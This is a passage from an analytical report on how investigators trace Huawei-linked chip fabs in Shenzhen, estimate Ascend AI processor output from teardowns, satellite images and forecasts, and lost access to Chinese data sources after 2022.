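To prevent diversion, the committee proposes that toolmakers sell only to the final user, notify the government of exports, inspect the fabs and put location trackers in suitable machines. The trackers would help most with diversion through warehouses and do little about a wafer bridge.

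### Chinese-made tools

As fabs buy more of their machines from Chinese suppliers, investigators have fewer to trace abroad. Chinese toolmakers had 14 percent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020, according to figures cited by the House committee. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in the journal American Affairs, predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will probably be able to run with half of its tools made in China. It reports that Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei's goal is roughly 70 percent self-sufficiency by the same year.

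These percentages give a sense of scale, but they measure different things, so they don't form a trend. If foreign suppliers' share of a fab's equipment spending fell from 86 percent to 50 percent, the fab's foreign purchases would shrink by about two-fifths. At 30 percent, they would shrink by nearly two-thirds.

The coverage of American records is shrinking faster than this suggests, because Chinese fabs can also switch to Japanese and European machines. The memory maker YMTC has worked without US tools since 2022 and CXMT since January 2025, according to *Innovation under Pressure*. SMIC is expanding parts of its production lines with a mix of Chinese and Japanese equipment.

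Lithography is the big exception. As of October 2025, China hadn't produced a commercially viable DUV machine, although SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype from Yuliangsheng, a company tied to SiCarrier. The EUV machine reported in Shenzhen is also a prototype. A new advanced fab would therefore still need imported lithography machines. Because these are expensive, few in number and mostly made by one company, they are the most useful kind of equipment for an investigator to follow.

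China has been stockpiling immersion lithography machines. It bought 70 percent of those ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022. Its orders for one older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The buyers said the machines were for older nodes, though this model can also make 7 nm chips. A company that has machines in storage, or can take them from an older fab, could equip a new plant without placing an order that anyone abroad would notice.

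A fab may also get Chinese tools from a company with the same owner. The House committee writes that one Shenzhen state group owns SiCarrier, PXW, SwaySure and Pensun, so a sale among them could leave no record outside the city. SiCarrier has money to expand, having raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of a subsidiary.

Investigators might then have to follow the parts instead. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. Patel and colleagues count fewer than 100 critical components, such as precision stages and radio-frequency generators, that come from specific suppliers. Parts are harder to follow than finished machines because many are small enough to ship by air and some have uses outside chipmaking.

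## Estimating what the plants produce

An analyst who has found a fab and traced some of its machines can estimate its output only by multiplying several numbers, most of which outsiders have to guess. The cleanroom's area and machines limit how many wafers the fab can start, and the die size and yield determine how many working chips each wafer gives. For an AI processor, a packaging plant then has to join the working dies to memory, so a memory shortage or packaging fault further reduces the number of finished products.

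### From floor area to processors

This example uses a hypothetical fab that makes dies for the Ascend 950DT, one of Huawei's newest AI processors. The figures for the building and machines are invented, but those for the chip come mainly from a 2026 study of Huawei's chip plans by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

1. **Floor area.** The fab has 15,000 square metres of cleanroom, and each monthly wafer start needs 1.5 square metres. That leaves room for 10,000 wafers a month.
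2. **Machines.** The fab has four immersion lithography machines. Each exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 70 percent of the time, which comes to about 100,000 exposures a month. If a wafer needs 40 exposures, each machine can support about 2,500 wafers a month, and the four together can support 10,000.
3. **Utilisation.** The fab is new and uses 40 percent of this capacity, so it processes 48,000 wafers a year.
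4. **Dies per wafer.** The 950DT contains two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A common approximation for the number of dies is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The second term removes the incomplete dies at the edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 143.
5. **Yield.** At 40 percent, the insiders' estimate for advanced chips made with older lithography tools, 57 dies on each wafer work. That makes 2.7 million working dies a year.
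6. **Packaging.** Each processor needs two dies, and 80 percent survive packaging. The result is about 1.1 million processors a year.

If only two lithography machines had arrived, capacity would be 5,000 wafers a month regardless of the hall's size. The next table shows how the number of finished processors changes with all four machines when yield and utilisation halve or double.

| Utilisation | 20% yield | 40% yield | 80% yield |
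|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 million | 0.55 million | 1.1 million |
| 40% | 0.55 million | 1.1 million | 2.2 million |
| 80% | 1.1 million | 2.2 million | 4.4 million |

The highest estimate is 16 times the lowest, for the same building with the same machines. Three different combinations give 1.1 million processors, so even someone who knew the exact output couldn't work out the yield from it.

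Memory supply could hold output below most of these estimates. The 96 GB version of the 950DT needs four stacks of high-bandwidth memory. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025), forecast that CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. If Huawei got all of them and they suited this chip, the packaging plant could start 500,000 processors and finish 400,000. Eight of the nine results in the table would fall to 400,000, and a higher die yield would only leave more dies unused.

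JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. At that pace, a fab that doubles its wafer starts in the summer won't produce more processors until the following year.

Yield also falls as dies get larger. In the simplest model it is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137 mm² phone chips work, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. By the same formula, the yield would be about 35 percent for the 950's dies and 18 percent for the 665 mm² dies in the 910C, Huawei's main AI processor in 2025.

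A wafer holds about 80 of the larger dies, so it would give 14 good ones, compared with 50 good smaller ones. An analyst who applied the 910C's numbers to the 950 would underestimate output more than threefold. Actual yields may be higher than this model's estimates, since a chip company can often disable the faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

Even rough arithmetic like this can reveal mistakes. Patel and colleagues wrote that 20,000 wafers a month at SMIC would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, the total would be 1.6 million a month even if every die worked. The Decoder's summary of the forecast said millions of chips a year, which fits the arithmetic much better.

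### The chip in the Mate 60 Pro

Investigators can avoid some guesswork by buying a product and examining its chips. On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a Kirin 9000s processor. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, soon announced that SMIC had made the chip with a 7 nm-class process. News agencies were reporting the result by 5 September (see TechCentral's *Teardown of Huawei Mate60 Pro shows China’s chip breakthrough*, 2023).

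The die measured 107 mm², 2 percent more than its predecessor, the Kirin 9000. TechInsights attributed the die to SMIC based on identifying features. Early laboratory results showed that the chip was more advanced than SMIC's 14 nm process but had larger features than 5 nm chips. The analysts then measured the spacing of the transistor gates, the fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) and the wires in the lowest metal layers. These measurements matched a 7 nm process, which SMIC calls N+2.

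Transistor spacing is very strong evidence of the process used to make a chip, because nobody can change it after the chip leaves the fab. The Kirin 9000s also showed progress by SMIC, whose earlier 7 nm chips were for cryptocurrency mining. CSIS notes that mining chips are easier to make because they lack the dense memory circuits of a phone processor. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* calls N+2 the most advanced process TechInsights had found in commercial use at a Chinese manufacturer that could make a complete phone processor without EUV.

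The teardown revealed much less about production. A working chip from a line with a 10 percent yield looks the same as one from a line with a 90 percent yield, and a handful of phones can't show whether SMIC made a hundred thousand processors or ten million. The published findings support the claim that SMIC could make such chips by mid-2023, but they don't identify the fab.

Phone sales give a rough idea of production volume. According to CSIS, Huawei's revised projections suggested sales of about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chip. Industry analysts with ties to Huawei's suppliers said the company expected to sell 60 million in 2024, most or all with chips from SMIC. At 550 chips per wafer and a 50 percent yield, the figures CSIS used elsewhere, 20 million phones need about 73,000 wafers and 60 million need about 218,000, or 18,000 a month. The sales figures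 were forecasts, and a lower yield would require more wafers, but these estimates suggest that phones alone could use much of SMIC's advanced capacity. Patel and colleagues say that in 2025 SMIC was still giving only a fairly small share of that capacity to AI dies, because phone chips made better business sense.

The Mate 60 Pro contained memory from the South Korean company SK Hynix, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the US sanctions. A teardown can identify who made a part, but not when Huawei got it or from whom.

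### TSMC's dies in Huawei's AI processors

Foreign parts caused a much bigger problem for estimates of Huawei's AI chips. In October 2024 TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei AI accelerator card, and ground down its processor for analysis. The processor was apparently an Ascend 910B, and TSMC had made it, according to heise online's *Surprise*. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. Bicheno (2024) recounts in *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* that the finding leaked to Bloomberg before TechInsights had published it, and that TSMC informed the US authorities.

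Reuters reported that Huawei had placed its orders through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company that TSMC could supply. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to TrendForce. If Reuters was right, anyone who had assumed that SMIC's 7 nm lines made every new Ascend chip had overestimated what Chinese fabs could produce.

According to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, US government sources told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies and that all of them had reached Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo.

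These figures are roughly compatible. Assuming TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers with about 4 million dies on them. Of those dies, 2 million would work at a 50 percent yield and 2.9 million at a 73 percent yield. Both yields are plausible for TSMC, so the purchase price isn't enough to determine which count is better.

The number of processors Huawei could build from this stock depends on the model, because a 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two. CSIS's sources said about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, so 2 million dies would make about 750,000 of them.

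For a while it was also unclear whether the 910C contained TSMC's dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* stated that the 910C "has nothing to do with TSMC" and had a single compute die, made by SMIC. TechInsights then took several 910Cs apart and reported in October 2025 that TSMC had made their dies and that the memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

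Notebookcheck reports that TSMC responded that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer product. This fits the explanation that Huawei was using up old stock, though TSMC had an interest in saying so. The samples show that some 910Cs contained TSMC dies, but not how many did. SMIC could have made the dies for the rest.

This uncertainty makes it very hard to calculate SMIC's output from Huawei's shipments. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, the shipments needed about 1.5 million dies, and the TSMC stock could have supplied most or all of them, depending on how many Huawei had used in 2024. Yet in the same article, they expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies that year, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, with many left unused for lack of memory.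 Shipments of 805,000 processors are therefore consistent with either very low or very high output at SMIC.

### Competing counts of Ascend production

Estimates for the same year differ severalfold, partly because some sources count dies and others count finished processors. The lowest prominent figure, at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025, came from Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the US Commerce Department, in testimony to Congress that June. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports Bloomberg's figures, which come from people familiar with Huawei's plans. *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* ("Huawei fights back, aiming to double AI chip shipments"), from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, relays the Wall Street Journal's figures, which come from people with knowledge of the matter.

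| Source and date | Year of output | Dies | Finished processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 2025 | Not given | At most 200,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | About 2.5 million at SMIC, calculated from their forecast | 805,000 |
| Bloomberg in Gulf News, September 2025 | 2025 | Up to 1 million | About 300,000 (910C only) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | Not given | 800,000 |
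| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2026 | Not given | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, using only Chinese HBM |
| Bloomberg in Gulf News, September 2025 | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | About 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a newer chip |
| Wall Street Journal in UDN, July 2026 | 2026 | Not given | About 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2026 | Not given | 1.5 million |

Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million for 2026 counts dies and is equivalent to 700,000 processors, less than half of either 1.5 million estimate. Its sources said the newer chip would contain four dies, so 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 newer chips with four each would use exactly 1.6 million. The projection also includes dies that Huawei already had in stock, so it isn't a forecast of what Chinese fabs would make that year.

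A die count depends on how "die" is defined. Epoch AI describes a purported picture of the 950PR, a sister model of the 950DT, that shows two compute dies between what appear to be separate input and output dies. An analyst could count two dies in such a chip, or four if the input and output dies are included.

Differences in units don't explain the whole disagreement about 2025. Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 910Cs, while Bloomberg's sources expected about 300,000. Patel and colleagues allot about eight memory stacks to each 910C, so they seem to mean complete processors rather than dies, although confusing the two would produce almost this difference. Bloomberg's figure consists of 200,000 that Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell and about 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects.

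Patel and colleagues call a "reported number of 200k" significantly off the mark. They don't name its source, but the figure matches Kessler's. Kessler spoke of Huawei's production capability, which might exclude processors assembled from TSMC dies. He published no calculation, so we can't tell whether he disagreed with SemiAnalysis about Chinese fabs or was counting something else.

The 2026 forecasts differ mostly because of memory. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would run out of foreign HBM and depend on CXMT. Epoch AI's total has four parts:

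- 750,000 950PRs, which probably use a slower kind of memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM, either stockpiled or smuggled
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

The 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM are close to what Patel and colleagues predicted. Their overall forecast was too low mainly because Huawei redesigned a processor around memory it could get. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei aimed the 950PR at the stage of running a model where fast memory matters less. A forecaster who was right about the factories could therefore still have missed half of the year's processors.

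Epoch AI notes that its estimate of 1.5 million is close to the Wall Street Journal's, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Half of Epoch AI's total comes from a Huawei shipment plan that Tom's Hardware had reported. The two estimates also differ on the mix of chips, with the newspaper's sources expecting about 750,000 from the whole 950 series and Epoch AI including 1.07 million. Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's memory production, so its estimate isn't fully independent of SemiAnalysis's either.

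Forecasts of fab capacity are just as uncertain. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese chipmakers hoped to triple their output of AI processors in 2026. One fab dedicated to Huawei's processors was due to start production by the end of 2025, and two more were to follow in 2026. Together they could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. The newspaper said it was unclear who owned the fabs, and Huawei disputed that it planned to open its own. The timing fits the plant in Guanlan that the newspaper had earlier said Huawei operated, so that plant could be one of the three.

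Bloomberg's sources called reported plans to triple output unrealistic, partly because of poor yields. Patel and colleagues repeated the claim about the fabs' combined output and said they believed Huawei owned and ran the fabs, but gave no evidence of ownership. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware was still writing about what the plants could produce "once fully operational".

The size of SMIC's own lines is also disputed. Patel and colleagues conservatively put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Wall Street Journal gave about 30,000 a month in 2025 for all Chinese makers of advanced chips, with a goal of more than 500,000 by 2030. The gap could partly reflect the difference between year-end capacity and output during the year. Under the assumptions in the worked example, new fabs would need 12 to 18 immersion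 machines to match a capacity of 30,000 to 45,000 wafers a month. China was importing roughly 90 of these machines a year, so their supply doesn't rule out the Financial Times's claim.

Later evidence suggests that Huawei was selling about as many processors as it could finish. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply couldn't keep up with demand. If so, sales are a fair guide to the number of finished processors, though not to the number of dies. In November, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gave Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. These figures include processors with dies made by TSMC.

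### What satellite images showed at Horinger

Outside images are much more useful for the site that Cottier and Bye studied, Huawei's large data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images, identified the type, size and number of the cooling units, and calculated how much heat the units could remove. This gave them the computing equipment's maximum power.

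The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the buildings in the north zone because they had so few cooling towers that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing hardware.

The images also gave clues about whether the buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses such signs to date the first building's operation to June 2025, 20 months after land clearing began, and that of two more to May and August 2026. It forecasts that the fourth will open in December.

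Epoch AI needed other sources to estimate the number of chips from the power figure. It assumed that the racks were 76 percent full, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. With three buildings running, that reduced 286 megawatts to 170. It then used Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to work out which chips would have been available for each building. It estimated that there were about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together, these have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

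Cottier and Bye consider the result plausible because it would account for 11 percent of the 910Cs sold. But they had already used the sales estimates to choose the chips, so their result for Horinger isn't independent evidence for those estimates. The images mainly support the power figure.

A fab also has cooling towers and a substation, but its power use is much less closely tied to its output. Much of the electricity goes to filtering air, running pumps and keeping the temperature steady, which the fab must do day and night even when it processes few wafers. A wafer full of defective dies takes as much energy as a good one. Analysts can't tell a 7 nm fab from a 28 nm one by its visible cooling, though this did distinguish the AI buildings at Horinger from ordinary ones. Even if an analyst could estimate a fab's wafer starts as accurately as Epoch AI estimated Horinger's computing power,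 the highest plausible figure would be about four times the lowest. If the yield could be anywhere between 20 and 80 percent, the highest estimate of working chips would be about 16 times the lowest.

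## How China restricted the sources

Most evidence about who controls the Shenzhen plants has to come from company registers, tender notices and industry contacts inside China. Foreigners began losing access to these sources in late 2022. Much of this loss resulted from general data-security and counter-espionage policy, though a few measures targeted the chip industry or people who study it. Some companies had also begun hiding their ties to Huawei years earlier, more because of US policy than Chinese policy.

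### Company databases

Wind, a Shanghai company that sells financial data, holds records on more than 200 million enterprises, according to the Taipei Times. Zhu and Xie (2023) reported for Reuters, in *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules*, that Wind began withholding some data from users outside mainland China in September 2022. By May 2023, the blocked data included companies' shareholding structures and ultimate controllers, which investigators most need to trace a fab's owner.

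Qichacha and Tianyancha, which republish China's company register, also closed to most foreign users. Qichacha began asking for a Chinese phone number, and Tianyancha became accessible only from mainland IP addresses, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). The restrictions extended to patents, procurement documents and statistical yearbooks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in investingLive's *Access to China economic & financial databases at Wind Information* (2023).

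Chip investigations can't have prompted the first of these limits. A Wind salesperson attributed them to the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose rules on security reviews for data exports took effect on 1 September 2022, a month before the US controls of October 2022 and Bloomberg's report on PXW. The data Wind first restricted included home sales, which are unrelated to semiconductors. Some Hong Kong branches of Chinese state-owned financial firms also lost access, according to Reuters reporting carried by ThePrint. A measure aimed at foreign investigators would probably have spared them.

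The later limits may have been partly a response to open-source research. According to The China Project, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that work by two Washington think tanks, CSET and CNAS, had contributed to Beijing's decision to close off some data. Some of that work concerned the Chinese military's use of AI. The report suggests that officials had noticed how much foreigners were learning from Chinese databases, but it doesn't link the decision to fabs.

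Determined researchers could still get much of the material. Some used virtual private networks to appear to be in China, and vendors on the shopping site Taobao sold data from the blocked services. Others could pay a specialist such as Datenna, a Dutch company that maps Chinese firms and their connections. Datenna opened a US subsidiary in 2023 as government demand rose, according to Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023). Qichacha data continued to appear in English-language reporting, including TechNode's 2025 story about HiSilicon's new chairman.

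The larger loss was probably the ability to check other people's work. US government reports had often cited Qichacha, and readers abroad could no longer easily open the entries they cited. The timing also mattered for the Shenzhen plants, PXW and SwaySure, because their clearest published ownership records date from 2021 and 2022. Investigators saw who the original owners were but had more trouble tracking any later changes.

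### Raids and the counter-espionage law

In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five local employees. The foreign ministry said Mintz was suspected of unlawful business operations. In April police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain. Chinese state television reported in May that security officers had also raided Capvision, an expert network that pays industry specialists to answer investors' questions.

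No published source connects these raids to chip plants, but they affected the kind of work needed to find out who directs a plant, as opposed to who owns it. Company registers don't show who places a plant's orders or what its yield is. A due-diligence firm can visit the registered office and ask suppliers who places the orders, and an expert network can find a former process engineer who knows the yield.

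Lawmakers widened the counter-espionage law in April 2023, and the changes took effect that July. The revised law covers "all documents, data, materials, and articles" related to national security, a term it does not define. Victor Shih, who directs a China research centre at the University of California San Diego, told The China Project that even using publicly available information could now count as a violation. This uncertainty may be enough to deter someone in Shenzhen from photographing a construction board for a foreign newspaper.

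The state security ministry also began posting public warnings about spies. Zhang's *'Resist temptations'* describes one that accused foreign organisations of tricking Chinese staff overseas into giving away high-tech industrial secrets. Such secrets would include chip technology, but the campaign covered much more than the chip industry.

Reporters kept visiting the plants. Bloomberg visited a Shenzhen construction site in late August 2023, less than two months after the revised law took effect, and the Financial Times visited the Guanlan area for its 2025 story. These visits are good evidence that large foreign news organizations could still do fieldwork, but much weaker evidence that it was safe for the Chinese people who helped them. All five detained Mintz employees were local staff, and a foreign reporter can usually leave the country.

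### The chip association's guidance

*Innovation under Pressure* reports that in 2024 the Chinese Semiconductor Industry Association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners about the industry. This is a different body from the American group that issued the 2023 warning about Huawei. The claim comes from half a sentence in that one source. The association's wording isn't public, so it's unclear whether this was a firm instruction or a reminder about trade secrets, and whether the government had asked for it.

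Paul Triolo, the China technology analyst who wrote *Innovation under Pressure*, had described a similar mood in CSIS's *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, published in March 2024. He wrote that the subject had become much more sensitive than in 2021 and that talking to people in the industry had become very challenging. This makes the guidance plausible, but both accounts are Triolo's, so the earlier one isn't independent confirmation.

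People in the industry kept talking to researchers. The footnotes of *Innovation under Pressure* cite conversations with unnamed industry observers through late 2025 and into January 2026. They also cite conversations with officials of SiCarrier, the toolmaker in Huawei's alleged network, including a senior official at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025. SiCarrier had then been on the US Entity List for three months and had more reason than most companies to keep quiet. But a company official at a trade fair has products to promote, and someone disclosing an awkward fact about Huawei's role would be taking a much greater risk.

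### The blacklisting of TechInsights

On 9 October 2025 China's Commerce Ministry put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list, a register of foreign organisations that it punishes for harming Chinese interests. TechInsights had identified SMIC's chip in the Mate 60 Pro and TSMC's dies in Huawei's AI processors. The listing bars it from trading with China or making new investments there. It also bars people and organisations in China from dealing with TechInsights, "particularly the transmission of data and provision of sensitive information", according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025).

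The last of these bans was unusual. Earlier listings had centred on trade and investment, according to *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), a bulletin from the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC. A ban on exporting goods does little harm to a research firm, which relies on information.

The ministry, MOFCOM, gave three reasons for the listings: military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China", and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It didn't say which reasons applied to which of the 14 entities. Most were defence companies, though the list in Bloomberg Law's *China Adds More Foreign Entities to Unreliable Entity List* (2025) also includes Recorded Future, an American firm that sells intelligence on cyber threats. The third reason fits TechInsights best. Its work had exposed TSMC to a possible fine of $1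 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*.

*Innovation under Pressure* states as fact that the ministry listed TechInsights for reporting that TSMC had made Huawei's chips through a third party. This is probably right, but it is an inference, because the ministry's statement doesn't mention Huawei. Bloomberg had published TechInsights' findings on the 910C earlier that month, which supports the inference. The timing also fits a wider trade dispute. Washington had added about a dozen Chinese firms to its own list the day before, according to ABS News Service's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns as Tech War Escalates* (2025), and China tightened its rare-earth export controls on the day it listed TechInsights. The dispute may explain the timing, but the teardowns explain why the ministry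 included a Canadian laboratory in a group made up mostly of arms makers.

TechInsights remained listed after the truce that followed. In November 2025 China eased its measures against American companies it had listed that March and April, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin, but TechInsights was in neither group. Global Trade Alert's *China*, a database entry on the October listings, gives no date for their removal and includes nine TechInsights subsidiaries among the companies affected.

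TechInsights can still take apart any Huawei product it can get outside China. Its *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) shows that it was still publishing on Chinese chipmakers in June 2026, although that commentary concerns a Pentagon list and did not require a new chip. The ban probably matters more for AI processors than for phones. Huawei sells millions of phones, and travellers carry them across borders every day. Most Ascend processors go into Chinese data centres, so TechInsights may need a seller in China who is willing to break the ban. A laboratory that China has not listed could do the work instead, but the ban on TechInsights may deter it.

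### What companies and local governments stopped publishing

Some chip suppliers were hiding Huawei's name well before the database limits. 3Peak did not name its largest customer when it listed its shares in September 2020, according to Kharon. Triductor often mentioned Huawei in press releases and social media posts before 2020, and has since deleted some of those references. The main motive was probably fear of American sanctions. Export controls therefore gave investigators a reason to look for the network but also made it harder to see. Kharon's method of searching old job advertisements works best on ties that are several years old, because companies that expect to be investigated can leave Huawei out of new ones.

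SMIC also became less open about its processes. In 2022 it stopped breaking down its quarterly revenue by process node, and in 2023 it removed its 14 nm process from its website. It now breaks down revenue by wafer size, which doesn't separate 7 nm chips from 28 nm chips because SMIC makes both on 300 mm wafers.

Writing for CSIS, Triolo predicted that Chinese companies would face pressure to show off successful products while obscuring how they had made them. His sources cited the Mate 60 as an example, saying that pressure from the highest levels led Huawei to launch it during the US commerce secretary's visit to Beijing in August 2023, over the company's objections. If so, TechInsights was able to examine the phone's chip earlier than Huawei wanted because of political pride.

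It is harder to tell how much local governments have cut back on disclosure. Shenzhen's state investment group dropped PXW and SiCarrier from its 2022 annual report, but it may have done so because it had sold or restructured its stakes. The Wall Street Journal reported limits on procurement documents, which suggests that tender notices became harder to access from abroad. This doesn't show that cities stopped publishing them, and contractors still need to see them to bid. The newspaper didn't list environmental assessments or land-sale results among the affected records. Neighbours and competing buyers also read these, so a blanket ban would be awkward. A city could still omit sensitive details from one plant's documents, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

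Censors can also remove a story after publication. In December 2025, Chinese media reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to buy $5.6 billion of Huawei's Ascend chips. All of those reports quickly disappeared, according to *Innovation under Pressure*, which doesn't identify who ordered their removal. An investigator who relies on Chinese local news therefore has to save each page on the day it appears.

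### Substituting one source for another

None of these measures limited commercial satellite images. Planet Labs and its competitors operate outside China and don't need its permission to photograph its territory. Planet Labs' images of Guanlan from April 2025 and Epoch AI's work on Horinger in 2026 both came after the main restrictions. Beijing could blacklist an image company, but the company would mostly just lose its Chinese customers. China also couldn't restrict records held by foreign toolmakers and governments, although those records gradually cover less as Chinese fabs switch to domestic tools.

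| Source | Change since 2022 | Main cause | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | Much harder to reach from abroad | General data rules | Private networks, resellers, specialist firms |
| People in the industry | More cautious, though some still talk | General security law, then chip-specific guidance | Former staff abroad, foreign suppliers |
| Customers' names | Fewer in company filings | Fear of US sanctions | Old job advertisements |
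| SMIC's process details | Fewer | Probably fear of further US controls | Teardowns |
| Tender notices | Harder to reach from abroad | General data rules | Contractors' websites and stock-exchange filings |
| Teardowns | Still possible, but samples are riskier to obtain | Measure aimed partly at chip research | Products bought abroad |
| Satellite images | No known Chinese limits | None | None needed |

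China's restrictions reduced the sources that link a building to Huawei more than those that show the building exists. To make that link, investigators have relied mainly on unnamed people. The Financial Times cited them for Huawei's role at Guanlan, and *Innovation under Pressure* uses them for much of its account of the Huawei network. These people may know more than any register records, but readers can't check what they say.

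Tessa Baker of CSET warned in 2023 that losing Chinese data could lead foreigners to exaggerate China's technical progress on the basis of "hearsay and anecdotes". The October 2024 letter from two members of Congress is a fair example of the risk, though it concerned ownership more than technology. It relied on a forum post for some of its claims about SwaySure. The restrictions may not explain the use of the post, since congressional staff could have paid for SwaySure's register entry. Unlike the post, however, the entry was by then no longer free or easy to open from Washington.

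## What the investigations found, missed and got wrong

Investigators usually learned early that a company was planning a chip plant, but only much later that Huawei might be behind it. The detection lag, measured from the start of construction to the first public report identifying the plant, therefore depends on what counts as identifying it. A report that names a company and its city gives investigators something to look for, but most investigators cared about the tie to Huawei.

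### How long detection took

The table gives the dates for five chip plants in Shenzhen and SiCarrier's toolmaking plant.

| Plant | Construction began | First named | First tied to Huawei | First published satellite image | US listing | First reported production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PXW | Early 2022 | 2022 | October 2022 | October 2022 | December 2022 | Pilot lines, start date not public |
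| SwaySure | April to December 2022 | June 2022 | August 2023 | May 2025 | December 2024 | A line reported as running in July 2026 |
| Pensun | Around June 2022 | August 2023 | August 2023 | October 2024 | December 2024 | None known |
| Pengjin | Before October 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024 | Not among the December 2024 additions | None known |
| SiCarrier, Guanlan | 2022 | 2022 (company only) | 2023 | May 2025 | December 2024 | Machines on show in March 2025 |
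| Huawei's own plant, Guanlan | 2022 | May 2025 | May 2025 | May 2025 | Huawei itself, May 2019 | None confirmed |

Several of these dates are approximate. According to eeNews Europe, which relayed Bloomberg's 2022 report, PXW bought its land for 158 million yuan (about $23 million) in December 2021, and one of its contractors won a wastewater contract soon afterwards. The same account mentions satellite images of the construction, so investigators were using such images at least two years before SemiAnalysis published its own. PXW and SiCarrier both appear in the 2021 annual report of the city's investment fund, Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, which says it issued the report in 2022.

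The forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, by Odin, huemens and others, reproduces the Financial Times's captions for Guanlan, which describe an April 2022 image of SwaySure's plot as taken before construction. TrendForce says that work began that year. Pensun's date has the weakest support because it comes from a supplier that worked for both PXW and Pensun and dated its deliveries to June 2022 without distinguishing between the two companies. The new Pensun fab that Patel and colleagues showed in October 2024 may also be a later building.

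These dates give the following lags. A negative number means that the name was public before construction began.

| Plant | Lag to first naming | Lag to the Huawei tie |
|---|---|---|
| PXW | Less than a year | 7 to 9 months |
| SwaySure | −6 to +2 months | 8 to 16 months |
| Pensun | About 14 months | About 14 months |
| Pengjin | Unknown | Unknown |
| SiCarrier, Guanlan | Less than a year (company only) | Less than 2 years |
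| Huawei's own plant, Guanlan | 29 to 40 months | 29 to 40 months |

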